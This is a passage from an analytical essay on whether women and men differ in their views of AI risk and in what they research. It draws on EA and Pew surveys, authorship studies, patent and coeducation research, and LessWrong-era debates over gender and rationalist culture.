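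Hoyle's theory can accommodate these cases. Hoyle treats gender as something people produce through stories and habits, so a woman can repeat a masculinist story just as a man can. That is reasonable, but it weakens the content claim. If women who join the movement tell the same stories as the men, recruiting more women may not change its picture of the future much.

Three authors are too few to establish that women write about transhumanism differently from men, and Firestone wasn't a transhumanist. Women who publish as transhumanists are as self-selected as the women who lead work on catastrophic risk. Vita-More's preference for a better body over no body might reflect a difference between women and men, or only one between a designer and a roboticist.

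## Whether men and women hold different views on AI and the future

Women tend to be more wary of AI than men, both in the general public and among AI experts. In effective altruism, however, men are more likely than women to rank longtermist causes, including AI risk, above poverty and mental health. This seems to be mainly because women in the movement care more about other causes, rather than less about AI, so the two findings need not conflict. Evidence from within AI safety is more limited, and the best-known comparison includes only about a dozen women.

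### What effective altruists prioritise

About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 EA Survey, from 1 (no resources) to 5 (the top priority). In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss averaged each person's ratings of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other threats to humanity's survival, then subtracted the person's average for two "neartermist" causes, global poverty and mental health. Men had higher scores than other respondents, even after controlling for age, ethnicity, student status, living in the United States, year of joining effective altruism and engagement with it. Elsey and Moss chart the size of the difference but don't give a number. Engagement generally made the most difference to the scores. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of the less engaged.

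The score is a person's rating of longtermist causes minus their rating of neartermist causes, so a man can score higher than a woman without caring more about AI. If he rates longtermist causes 4 and neartermist causes 3.5, and she rates both 4, he scores 0.5 and she scores 0, even though they rate longtermist causes the same.

In Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020*, more engaged men and non-men (mostly women) gave longtermist causes similar ratings, but non-men rated neartermist causes higher at every level of engagement. In 2022, too, men gave lower ratings to poverty, mental health and animal welfare.

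In the 2024 round, the analysts dropped the score and asked respondents to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Men gave slightly more to longtermist causes, but the analysts called the difference marginal. Women and non-binary people prioritized climate change and mental health more highly than men did. The analysts did not single out a gender difference on AI risk.

Controlling for engagement may also hide part of the difference. Some women who favour poverty relief may become less involved because the movement now emphasises AI, and a comparison of equally engaged men and women would miss this effect. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in the movement.

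"Longtermist" is also a loose label for these causes. One reader objected that people who expect dangerous AI within a few years can work on it for the sake of those already alive. Moss replied that the scores do track people's stated beliefs, with a correlation of 0.46 between the score and agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration. That is fairly strong for a single survey question, but it leaves almost four fifths of the variation in the scores unexplained.

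Men and women also differed on some of the underlying ideas. Men were more likely to agree that the very long-term future matters most, and that most of the future's expected value will come from digital minds or other non-biological beings. They were also more comfortable with projects that will probably fail but could do enormous good. But they were less likely to agree that ants have more than a 10% chance of feeling anything, such as pain, so men in the movement don't consistently extend their concern further than women do.

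### Alignment researchers and trainees

AE Studio's 2024 survey is the usual source for the claim that women bring a different outlook to AI safety. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also slightly less likely to think the work requires a background in computer science, mathematics or engineering, and more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines. AE Studio concluded that men and women had "meaningfully different views" and suggested recruiting more women.

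However, these comparisons rest on only 12 or 13 women. With so few, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.85 standard deviations, which is larger than most differences between men's and women's attitudes. Replacing two or three of the women with others could have removed a slight difference or doubled it. Men and women also had a good deal in common on the question about other disciplines, since more than 55% of the whole sample wanted the field to become more multidisciplinary.

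Commenting on AE Studio's results, the training programme MATS compared research interests in a much larger sample, 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, leaned most towards men. AI governance leaned most towards women, and cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together for mutual benefit, also leaned towards women.

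When most applicants are men, a topic can attract more men than women even if each woman is more likely to choose it. For example, if 70 men and 30 women apply, and 30% of the men and 50% of the women choose governance, the governance group would have 21 men and 15 women.

MATS linked women's interest in cooperative AI to their preference for coexistence in AE Studio's survey. The link is loose, because someone can study how trading programs avoid ruinous price wars without having a view on whether humans should control those programs. MATS also suggested that the differences in interests follow from what people studied, since most software engineers are men and most people in the humanities are women. Comparing male and female applicants with the same degree would show how much of the difference their field of study doesn't explain.

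### AI experts and the American public

The largest comparison of male and female experts comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people who had spoken or published at AI conferences, about 213 of them women, and put the same questions to 5,410 American adults. Both surveys took place in the second half of 2024.

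| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| It will be equally positive and negative | 19% | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| It will be negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| Not sure | 6% | 5% | 12% | 19% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
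| AI's designers take women's views into account well | 50% | 27% | 33% | 22% |

Female experts were 27 percentage points less likely than male experts to be optimistic, but few of them were outright pessimists. Most of the gap came from women who chose "equally positive and negative" instead of a positive answer. Among the public, more of the gap came from women who were unsure.

McClain and colleagues report a wider gender gap among experts than in the public when measured in percentage points (27 against 10), but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect. Female experts were also considerably more optimistic than men in the public, so working in AI, or choosing to, is associated with a bigger difference in outlook than being male is.

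Experts at companies were only eight points more likely to be positive than experts at universities, so even if every man worked at a company and every woman at a university, the difference between sectors would explain less than a third of the gap between male and female experts. Age explains even less, but research topic may matter more. The conferences ranged from trade shows to academic meetings on fairness and ethics, and a woman who studies biased hiring software may be wary because of her subject. The response rate was only 12%, and Pew did not weight the answers, so the gap among all AI experts could be larger or smaller.

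Studies of training and familiarity have had mixed results. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the effects of age and gender shrink as people become more ready to use technology, which is hard to reconcile with a wide gap among experts. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), a study of 139 students, men and women did not differ significantly in their awareness of AI's risks, but computer science students were more aware of them than students outside computing and data science. The sample was too small to rule out a gender difference of almost half a standard deviation, and being aware of a risk is different from worrying about it.

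### What people worry about

The gap has persisted as AI has become familiar. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, found that trust in AI was low among both sexes and lower among women. Women were more likely to associate AI with worry and anxiety, and men with curiosity and excitement.

The Shorenstein researchers also had records of what people did on their computers. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say that they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference. Men who used AI spent more of their browsing time on it than women who used it (4.6% against 2.9%). Some gender differences in surveys may therefore reflect how people describe themselves as well as what they do.

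Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and her colleagues tried to explain the gap with a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Asked whether the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits, women gave an average rating of 4.87 on a ten-point scale and men 4.38, according to NDTV. The women's average was about half a point, or 11%, higher, which some coverage misreported as women being 11% more likely to think the risks were greater.

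Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that the researchers favour two explanations for the difference, that women are more averse to risk and that they are more exposed to harms such as job loss. The researchers measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The gender gap in support for AI disappeared when respondents considered a case in which AI was certain to create jobs.

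Magistro takes this as a sign of women's aversion to uncertainty. But a guarantee of jobs would also reassure someone who feared losing hers, so the result fits the exposure explanation too. Munis (2026) gives that explanation some support, reporting in *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most* that AI is three times more likely to automate the jobs women hold. Yet in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing workers.

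Women in the same survey were slightly more afraid of a revolt by machines, with an average of 3.10 against 2.95 for men. Few studies include a question so close to the scenarios AI-safety researchers discuss. The difference is only about 0.12 standard deviations, and it was one of nine comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) draws on two waves of a British government survey with 9,172 respondents. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among some young, digitally fluent people with serious concerns about AI's social effects, though when many subgroups are compared, the widest gap is usually partly due to chance.

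Stephany and Duszynski object to treating women's caution as a lack of skill or confidence. They argue that it may be a reasonable response to real problems such as privacy leaks and biased outputs. If so, men's lower level of worry should not be the standard for women. The argument is sound, but the survey can't show which sex is closer to the right level of worry. It also can't show that worry keeps women from using AI, because using AI less may make people worry more.

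### The white male effect

In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a similar gap in a survey of about 1,500 Americans, who had rated a long list of environmental and health hazards. White men saw less risk than white women, but non-white men and women gave similar ratings. The difference came mostly from about 30% of the white men, who rated the hazards as very small. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and to trust the authorities more. This pattern became known as the white male effect.

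Biology is an unlikely cause, because a biological difference between men and women should have made non-white men less worried too. Slovic and his colleagues suggested that white men see less danger in technology because they do more to create and control it, and gain more from it.

Critics have questioned whether being white and male explains the effect. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic and Mertz, argued in 2007 that worldviews explain it better. On their account, people who value hierarchy and individual freedom dismiss a danger when admitting it would threaten activities that give them status, such as running a factory or owning a gun. In a 2011 study in Sweden, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found no significant difference between men and women in perceived risk, but people with a foreign background saw more risk than native Swedes. They concluded that the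 effect depends on which groups in a society are unequal and by how much.

The gender part of the effect seems to hold for AI, but the racial part does not. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), based on a survey of 1,330 Americans, lists gender among the main factors connected with concern about AI and describes race as an inconsistent predictor in earlier research. In Pew's survey of the public, 8% of white adults were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 12% of Black, 16% of Hispanic and 24% of English-speaking Asian adults. If half the white adults were men, at most about 16% of white men could have been more excited than concerned, even if no white women were.

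In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, the opposite of the relationship found in 1994. Each standard deviation increase in conservatism was associated with a 0.22 standard deviation increase in the perceived risk of driverless cars. Men still saw less risk than women, so conservative views can't explain the gender gap for AI as they might for pesticides or nuclear power.

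More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If the white male effect applied to the AI-safety community, we would expect its mostly male and highly educated members to play down the dangers of AI instead. People enter the field because they are worried, so their views are weak evidence about men in general. But critics can't use the white male effect to argue that these men take AI too lightly. They could argue that the men neglect dangers that mostly threaten other people, but they would need separate evidence for that.

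### Why women in EA seem to differ from women in the public

Public surveys measure how people feel about AI, while the EA Survey measures which causes respondents think the movement should prioritize with its limited resources. A woman can worry more about AI than a man does and still prefer funding malaria nets first. The 2020 results fit this explanation well, because engaged men and women rated longtermist causes similarly but differed on poverty and mental health.

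The two kinds of survey also cover different dangers. For effective altruists, "AI risk" usually means a catastrophe such as human extinction, whereas the British respondents worried about mental health, jobs and the environment. If women's extra worry is mostly about such everyday harms, it probably wouldn't raise their ratings of AI risk in the EA Survey. The tiny gap between men and women in fear of a machine revolt supports this explanation.

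Another possibility is that a single trait, caution about risk, produces both findings. Suppose one charity will certainly save 100 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 10,000. Each saves 100 on average, but a cautious donor may prefer the first. That donor may also be wary of AI, whose benefits are uncertain. The evidence so far fits this explanation, since men in the EA Survey were more willing than others to be "roughly risk-neutral", meaning to judge projects by their average result even if they might achieve nothing.

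Caution could also lead people to favour work on AI safety, because that work is a kind of insurance against disaster. Caution can therefore explain the gender difference only if women mind wasting their own effort more than they mind leaving a disaster unprevented. The EA Survey has the data to test this. Elsey and Moss analysed risk neutrality and priorities separately, but if adding people's answers about risk neutrality to the model removed most of the gender difference in priorities, the explanation would look strong.

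A reader of their results suggested that people who live far from suffering find it easier to favour future generations. Another reported that the women in a local EA group cared more about poverty and animals, and distrusted technological fixes for problems that technology had caused. As a crude test of the first idea, people in the United States, a rich country, should have been more longtermist than others in the survey, but in 2022 they were slightly less so. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because many effective altruists elsewhere also live in rich countries, and the 2024 analysts decided that comparing the US with everywhere else was misleading.

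Selection probably also contributes. A woman angry about biased hiring software may join the AI ethics community and never see an EA Survey. Within effective altruism, women unconvinced by longtermism may leave, and the women who stay engaged may be those whose views of AI resemble the men's. But people also change their minds while they stay. Among respondents who had switched causes by 2019, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and most seemed to be moving towards the long-term future. Only a study that followed the same men and women from their first event could distinguish the effect of people leaving from the effect of people being persuaded.

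### How much more women would change a group's average

A community's average opinion depends on the share of women and on the gap between the sexes. Leaving out non-binary members, if w is the share of women, the average is

w × (women's average) + (1 − w) × (men's average).

Women made up about 26% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. Raising their share from 26% to 50% would move the average view by 0.24 times the gap between women's and men's averages, provided that the new women think like those already there.

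Women's fear of a machine revolt averaged only 0.15 points higher than men's. The group's average would rise by less than 0.04 points, which hardly anyone would notice.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, men and women differ widely on whether AI will have a positive effect on the United States. In a group with the same views and 26% women, 56% would expect a positive effect. With 50% women, 49.5% would. This shift of 6.5 points is modest compared with the 39-point gap between the experts and the public, but it would turn a majority into a minority, which could matter a great deal if the group decided things by vote.

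The result depends on which women join. Suppose a group of 74 men and 26 women recruits 48 more women to reach an even split. If the recruits resembled women in the general public, of whom only 12% expect a positive effect, the share of the group expecting one would fall to about 42%. If they were as optimistic as the male experts, it would rise to 58%. An organisation that recruits women from the same laboratories and forums as its men should expect less change than one that recruits them elsewhere.

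The formula also weights everyone's opinion equally. If the same few people kept deciding which projects to fund, hundreds of new members might change a survey average without affecting where the money goes.

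## Whether the gender of researchers changes what gets researched

Attitude surveys can't show whether a mostly male field studies different things, because people with different opinions can still do the same research. Studies of what researchers publish provide better evidence. There is good evidence from medicine and American universities that the presence of women leads to more research about women. In AI, women make up a larger share of researchers in fairness and ethics than in other subjects. It is unclear whether women brought those subjects into the field or were drawn to them. Nobody seems to have published a count of the men and women who write AI-safety papers.

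### The wording of AI papers

In 2019, analysts at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, tried to test whether having more women in AI would change the research, as campaigners often assume. They pointed out that nobody had tested this before. For *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, they collected 74,407 AI papers from an online repository. A commercial service guessed the authors' genders from their names, and the analysts discarded guesses with an estimated accuracy below 80%. Women were 13.8% of the remaining authors, and 25.4% of the papers had at least one female author.

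The analysts then used software to turn each paper's abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with related vocabulary had similar lists. Within each country, year and subject, they checked whether papers with a female author resembled one another more than they resembled papers by men alone. The papers with a female author generally did, for machine learning and for technology's effects on society, in Britain, Canada and the United States in 2012 and 2015.

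Nesta based its description of women's papers as "more applied and socially aware" on a narrower comparison. Its analysts listed the 25 most prominent terms in British papers about technology and society from those two years. The papers with a female author featured "fairness", "mental", "health", "gender" and "personality", but also "rumours" and "bots".

This is weak evidence. Calling a list of words socially aware is a judgement, and one busy research group could supply several of the words in a country's papers on one subject. The analysts also compared many combinations of country, year and subject, so some differences would appear by chance.

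Team size also complicates the comparison, because larger teams are more likely to include a woman. If 13.8% of authors are women and teams form at random, about 26% of two-author papers will include a woman, compared with 59% of six-author papers. A project that uses hospital records may need a large team whoever leads it, so the vocabulary of papers with and without a female author could differ even if men and women had the same interests.

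Newer studies have more data but provide less evidence about subject matter. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,000 AI researchers and found that papers with a female first author differed in style: they were longer, had catchier titles and used more positive emotion words. It also found that people tend to write papers with others of their own gender. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (2021) concluded that men and women both work across a wide range of AI subjects, with women's range slightly narrower, but this doesn't show whether they favour the same subjects.

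### Who writes about AI ethics and AI safety

Critics often contrast AI ethics with AI safety, describing the first as led by women, many of them women of colour, and the second as led by men. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in 2023 that a "demographic monoculture" shapes AI safety.

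Three counts help check this contrast, though none measures AI safety directly. *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse* (Acuna and Liang) compared 381 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 14,179 from ten leading computer science conferences, using a model that guesses gender and race from names. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) recorded the pronouns in the online profiles of 750 prominent authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with language. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) guessed authors' gender from their first names in the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk.

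| Authors | Share who are men | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics conferences, 2018–2020 | 67.6% | Acuna and Liang |
| Computer science conferences, 2018–2020 | 78.8% | Acuna and Liang |
| Language processing: fairness, bias and ethics | about 66% | Tint |
| Language processing: other subjects | about 82% | Tint |
| Existential and global catastrophic risk | about 75% | Jehn and colleagues |

Men are the majority in every row, including AI ethics, but women are almost twice as common among Tint's fairness authors as among the others. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and geography doesn't explain it either. Fewer of the fairness authors work in Asia (10%, against 27% of the others), but even if none of the authors in Asia were women, women would be 38% of the fairness authors outside Asia and 25% of the other authors outside Asia.

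The evidence for the racial part of the contrast is weaker. Acuna and Liang estimated that 3.4% of authors at the ethics conferences were Black, not significantly more than the 2.7% at the computer science conferences. White authors made up 52% at the ethics conferences and 37% at the computer science ones, partly because researchers in China wrote many of the computer science papers and almost none of the ethics papers. These estimates are based on names, which are a poor guide to race, especially for Black Americans with common English surnames. No published figure covers women of colour.

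But a small minority can still lead a field. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru helped to found AI ethics with a 2018 study showing that face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a year-long study of three AI ethics conferences, Tafesse concludes that scholars of colour have set much of the field's agenda but are still underrepresented at its conferences. The critics' description therefore fits the field's best-known figures better than its authors as a whole.

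For AI safety, the closest substitute comes from Jehn and colleagues, who describe their cluster of AI papers as quite skewed towards men. None of the ten most prolific authors in the whole literature they studied was a woman, while papers on pandemics and biotechnology came closest to an even split. Their AI cluster only loosely matches AI safety, because it includes papers on the ethics of digital minds and some that dismiss the danger. It would also miss most technical safety papers, which appear at machine-learning conferences and may never mention existential risk.

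### Whether gender could explain the difference in content

Silva and Oduro analyzed conference papers and found that 78% of AI ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of AI safety abstracts. Part of this gap comes from their definitions. They defined ethics papers as research on harm to people, and they did not count an abstract as mentioning such harm if it mentioned only catastrophic risk. A paper on preventing human extinction could therefore be among the 89% of safety papers counted as not mentioning harm to people.

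Even if the gap were entirely real, the authors' gender could explain only part of it. Suppose that first authors choose their papers' subjects, that women are 32% of first authors in ethics and 10% in safety, and that men and women each choose subjects the same way in both fields. If every woman wrote about harm to people and no man did, the gap would be 22 points. The actual gap is 67 points, so at least two thirds of it must come from differences between people of the same sex in the two fields. The 10% is borrowed from surveys of alignment researchers, but even with no women in safety, gender could explain only 32 points.

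The subject of research may also affect the gender mix of the people who study it. Tint suggests that people who have experienced unfairness are more likely to study it, and that students then follow role models who resemble them. Supervisors in other subjects may favour students like themselves, which would push women towards fairness research. On this account, women choose or are steered into fields that already study fairness, more than they change what a field studies.

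### Inventors and women's health

Medical patents allow a better comparison, because men and women often work on the same diseases. Koning, Samila and Ferguson studied all American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 in *Who do we invent for?* (2021). They ran the text of 441,504 patents through National Library of Medicine software that labels a document's subject and whether it concerns women or men in particular (Koning, *Too few women get to invent*, The Conversation). Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health, and patents by mostly female teams were 18% more likely.

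Koning and colleagues found the same pattern within research areas and across decades. It is therefore unlikely to come from women clustering in specialties such as obstetrics, where almost any invention is for women, or from female inventors and women's health patents both becoming more common over time for unrelated reasons.

The study is still observational, so the topic may determine the gender of the team. For example, a company that has already decided to develop a test for endometriosis may recruit women to work on it. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier version of the research, offers some evidence against this. The effect was stronger when the lead inventor was a woman, as one would expect if women were choosing the projects. But a company could also pick a woman to lead a project it had already chosen.

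*Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) estimates that there would have been about 6,500 more inventions for women if not for the shortage of female inventors. The estimate assumes that inventors' gender causes the whole difference between what men and women invent, and that the missing women would have invented the same kinds of things as the women who did become inventors.

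A 35% difference between individuals also has a fairly small effect on a whole field. If 10% of men's patents and 13.5% of women's focused on women's health, raising women's share of inventors from a quarter to a half would increase the number of such patents by about 8%.

### Universities that began to admit women

Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women. The number of women at these universities rose quickly, for reasons that probably had little to do with research. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Francesca Truffa and Ashley Wong (2025) estimate that admitting women increased the universities' publications on gender-related topics by 44%, mainly through research on female subjects and on differences between the sexes. They identified these publications by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

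Feminism was making gender-related research more common everywhere, so comparing each university before and after it admitted women could not have isolated the effect of coeducation. Truffa and Wong therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the general trend. Suppose a university published 10 gender-related papers a year before it admitted women and 20 afterwards, while similar universities that made no change in those years went from 10 to 15. The method attributes five of the ten extra papers to the general trend and the other five to coeducation, which is an increase of a third (20 instead of 15) rather than a doubling.

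The method assumes that the universities would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would overstate the effect if, for example, a university admitted women because its professors were already becoming interested in feminism. It helps that the 76 changes happened at different times, since no single national event can explain them all.

The universities gained more female researchers and more people interested in gender, but much of the increase in research on women came from men who already worked there. The American Economic Association, which published the study, summarises the rise as driven mostly by established male researchers. Teaching women, or working at a university that had them, apparently led these men to take up new questions.

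This finding changes what the content claim predicts. If only researchers' own gender affected what they study, a group's research would change roughly in proportion to the number of women who joined. If contact with women also matters, a modest number of women could change what many men study, and counting papers by women would miss most of the effect.

### How far these results apply to AI safety

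Both studies measured research about women, the subject on which female researchers are most likely to differ from men. They support the prediction that more women in AI safety would lead to more work on harms to women, such as chatbots that help stalkers, but they are weak evidence that research on other dangers would change. McGill University's *Patently harmful* also found that female inventors were more likely to test whether treatments for diseases that both sexes get, such as heart disease, affected men and women differently. A safety researcher could similarly test whether a chatbot's safeguards protect women and men equally well.

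The effect of researchers' gender on what gets researched is probably smaller in AI safety, because its groups mostly attract people who are already worried about AI. Universities that admitted women did not select them for agreeing with their professors about which questions mattered. Selection may not remove every difference, however, since the women in the patent study had also chosen a male-dominated career and their inventions still differed from men's.

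The definition of AI safety also complicates the question, because a safety researcher who starts studying biased hiring software may no longer count as one, whereas a historian who starts writing about women is still a historian. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language, themselves a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as a matter of ethics, and of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. If women change some researchers' interests, the change may look like people moving to AI ethics while the content of AI safety stays the same.

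AI safety and AI ethics researchers have limited contact, which matters if that is how new ideas spread. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship at 12 conferences and reports that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The separation isn't complete, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. But women who work in AI ethics probably have less influence on safety researchers than female students had on the professors who taught them.

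Safety researchers who depend on grants may also be less free to change subject than tenured professors are.

MATS would be a good place to look for the coeducation effect, because more women now apply, most of its mentors have been men, and the mentors' papers are public. Someone could check whether mentors who supervised more women later changed their research topics more than other mentors did. Mentors help choose their trainees, though, so such a pattern wouldn't prove that supervising women caused the change. A man who already planned to move into AI governance might take on more women because more women apply to work in that field.

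## Online debates and social life as evidence of a masculinist culture

Women in the rationalist and effective altruist communities have publicly complained since at least 2009 about harsh arguments, clumsy or unwanted advances, and readers who discount personal experience. Many members, including some of the most respected men, took the complaints seriously. Others defended blunt debate or answered that feminists were shaming shy men. These exchanges are good evidence that some members treated a masculine style of argument as the normal way to reason, but poor evidence of how many did.

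### What a thread can show

People with strong feelings are more likely to comment on a forum. Suppose 5% of a forum's 1,000 readers are hostile to feminism, and a fifth of them comment on a post about sexism, compared with 2% of everyone else. The thread would have ten hostile commenters and 19 others, so about a third of the commenters would be hostile, compared with 5% of the readers. Women's comments are also unrepresentative, since women with a grievance have more reason to write, while those who have left the forum don't write at all.

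Forum threads are more useful as evidence of norms, because people adjust to what they expect others to accept. For example, a writer may apologise in advance for mentioning feelings, or nobody may object to an insult. But a forum's norms may not hold at a dinner or in an office.

### LessWrong in 2009

Yudkowsky raised the subject in LessWrong's first year, in *Of Gender and Rationality* (2009). He wrote that there was no such thing as masculine probability theory, so the site's male majority needed explaining. He listed nine possible causes and suggested remedies for most. One possible cause was that LessWrong was more combative than good reasoning requires, and that men didn't notice because they were used to it. He added that a site run mostly by women might have the opposite fault, too much agreement. Another possible cause was that LessWrong had the right amount of argument but women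 disliked it. The rest included upbringing, the sex of the authors and inborn differences. He also wondered whether women were simply less visible online, since meetups seemed less male than the comments.

Critics who call the culture masculinist face the hard task of distinguishing the conflict that good reasoning needs from the conflict that men merely tolerate. In the comments, one woman said that boys who play roughly learn that teasing is friendly, while many girls encounter roughness only when an adult is scolding them. She had noticed that she took her boss's corrections much harder than her male colleagues did. Another reader, who had followed the site for about a year and rarely posted, found it cliquey and said that several people at once would demolish any incorrect comment. But a woman who had found university programmes for women in mathematics dull warned that groups usually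 recruit more women by watering down whatever makes them distinctive.

One commenter said single men had a selfish reason to recruit women, and hoped his next girlfriend would be a rationalist. In the comments on a 2013 rerun of *Of Gender and Rationality*, a reader complained that examples in some posts implied that the community saw men as intellectual peers and women as things to look at.

In his follow-up, *My Way*, Yudkowsky described trying to imagine Jeffreyssai, a fictional teacher of rationality in his stories, as a woman. He couldn't, because the character taught in a fatherly way. Yudkowsky concluded that much of his own approach to rationality was "specifically male", and suspected that even more of it was specific to him. So the site's founder recognised that its model of a great reasoner was masculine, but he treated this as a limit of his own approach rather than a sign that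 women reason badly.

### The "LW Women" series

In 2012 and 2013, a LessWrong member called Daenerys published a series on the site made up of about 18 pages of anonymous submissions from seven women. The site had fewer than 100 women, according to its latest survey at the time. Daenerys thought men's voices were drowning out women's, and that many women kept quiet because disagreeing felt like swimming upstream. The first instalment carried a warning that it was a collection of anecdotes and not a logical argument, evidently because Daenerys expected some readers to dismiss it for that reason.

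One contributor described a meetup at which a man asked a young woman whether she actually read LessWrong or whether someone had dragged her there. He explained that most women who came had been brought by somebody else. The woman was an avid reader, and told him she wasn't offended. The contributor was angry at the time, but later called the remark a genuine mistake and wished she had been more charitable. The story shows how a male majority can make women feel like outsiders without anyone disliking them. Even if the man was right about most of the women there, he could have asked her which posts she liked.

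Another contributor, in Daenerys's instalment on misogyny, attacked the writing of "pickup artists", who teach men techniques for seducing women. She also rejected the claim, which she had seen on the site, that women call men creepy for being unattractive or low in status. She was comfortable when an unattractive man touched her in a friendly way, but uneasy when an attractive student stared at her for a long time at a party. The man who alarmed her most was a prospective boss. Her examples refute the idea that creepiness is only about looks or status, though they can't show how often women use the word unfairly.

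One reader urged others to learn from the women's evidence even if they disliked the argument. Another replied that evidence is worth less when its author has probably selected it, and mentioned conspiracy theorists who collect evidence that a school shooting was staged. The principle is sound, but it also applies to persuasive essays about the dangers of AI. To show a double standard, a critic would need to find readers who applied it to the women's evidence but not to those essays.

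The contributors disagreed with one another. One enjoyed traditional femininity and flirting, and some commenters suspected she was a troll. A woman replied that she was glad to read about an experience like her own, because the earlier instalments had made her think she was unusual.

### Aaronson's comment and Alexander's "Untitled"

The best-known quarrel began on the blog of Scott Aaronson, then a computer scientist at MIT. In December 2014, MIT removed a celebrated physicist's recorded lectures from its website after finding that he had harassed online students. Aaronson thought MIT should treat the physicist as harshly as he deserved, but regretted losing the lectures. *Nerd vs. bro* (Reagle, 2018), a study of how self-described geeks respond to feminist criticism, recounts that an engineer accused Aaronson of ignoring the victims' trauma and called this an exercise in privilege.

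Aaronson answered in what became known as comment 171, which Scott Alexander quotes at length in his essay *Untitled* (2015). From the age of 12 until his mid-twenties, Aaronson wrote, he had been terrified that women would discover he was attracted to them and treat him as a criminal. Workshops on preventing sexual assault listed many things that might be harassment but nothing that definitely wasn't. He had suicidal thoughts and begged a psychiatrist for drugs to chemically castrate him. He still believed that no woman owed nerdy men anything and was "97%" on board with feminism, but he could not see himself as privileged.

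The journalist Laurie Penny replied sympathetically in *On Nerd Entitlement* (2014). Penny had been just as lonely and frightened as a teenager, then met sexism when trying to escape into intellectual life. Penny argued that men can suffer despite their privilege, but without that extra obstacle. In Penny's view, boys who were once outcasts now held much of the power in technology, and if they still felt powerless, they would be slow to listen to people who had also faced sexism or racism. Penny also observed that Aaronson had mentioned women only as people who might have relieved his pain.

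Aaronson said in *What I believe* that he had cut passages about his wife and other women to protect their privacy. A critic can easily misjudge someone's view of women from what a single comment leaves out. He also conceded that he had benefited from being male, white and straight, but said he would have given up all three advantages at once to stop being miserable.

Alexander's essay was much angrier. He argued that calling nerds "entitled" hurts the wrong people, because a man who already thinks his desires are monstrous will take it as confirmation. He wrote that decent people stop slut-shaming when women say it makes them miserable, but feminists respond to the same complaint from men about nerd-shaming by writing articles about nerds' entitlement. Penny had blamed patriarchy for Aaronson's misery, and Alexander answered that people use the word both for harmful gender roles in general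 and for men's power over women. Even if gender roles make a man miserable, he argued, giving women more power won't necessarily help him, and some feminists may be reinforcing those roles.

Alexander was less convincing when he called the shaming an inescapable part of daily life. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted this in Econlib's *Shy Male Nerds* (2015). Caplan admired Alexander's writing on the subject and estimated that 95% of his own friends were male nerds, yet he had seen the problem almost exclusively in Alexander's posts. He pointed out that Alexander went out of his way to read hostile feminists. Critics who search LessWrong for its worst comments may likewise overestimate how common such comments are.

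The first version of Alexander's essay cited a dating-site experiment in which a woman of average attractiveness received 76 messages in four months and a comparable man received two. He later cut the figures, saying his commenters had persuaded him not to join a contest over who suffers more.

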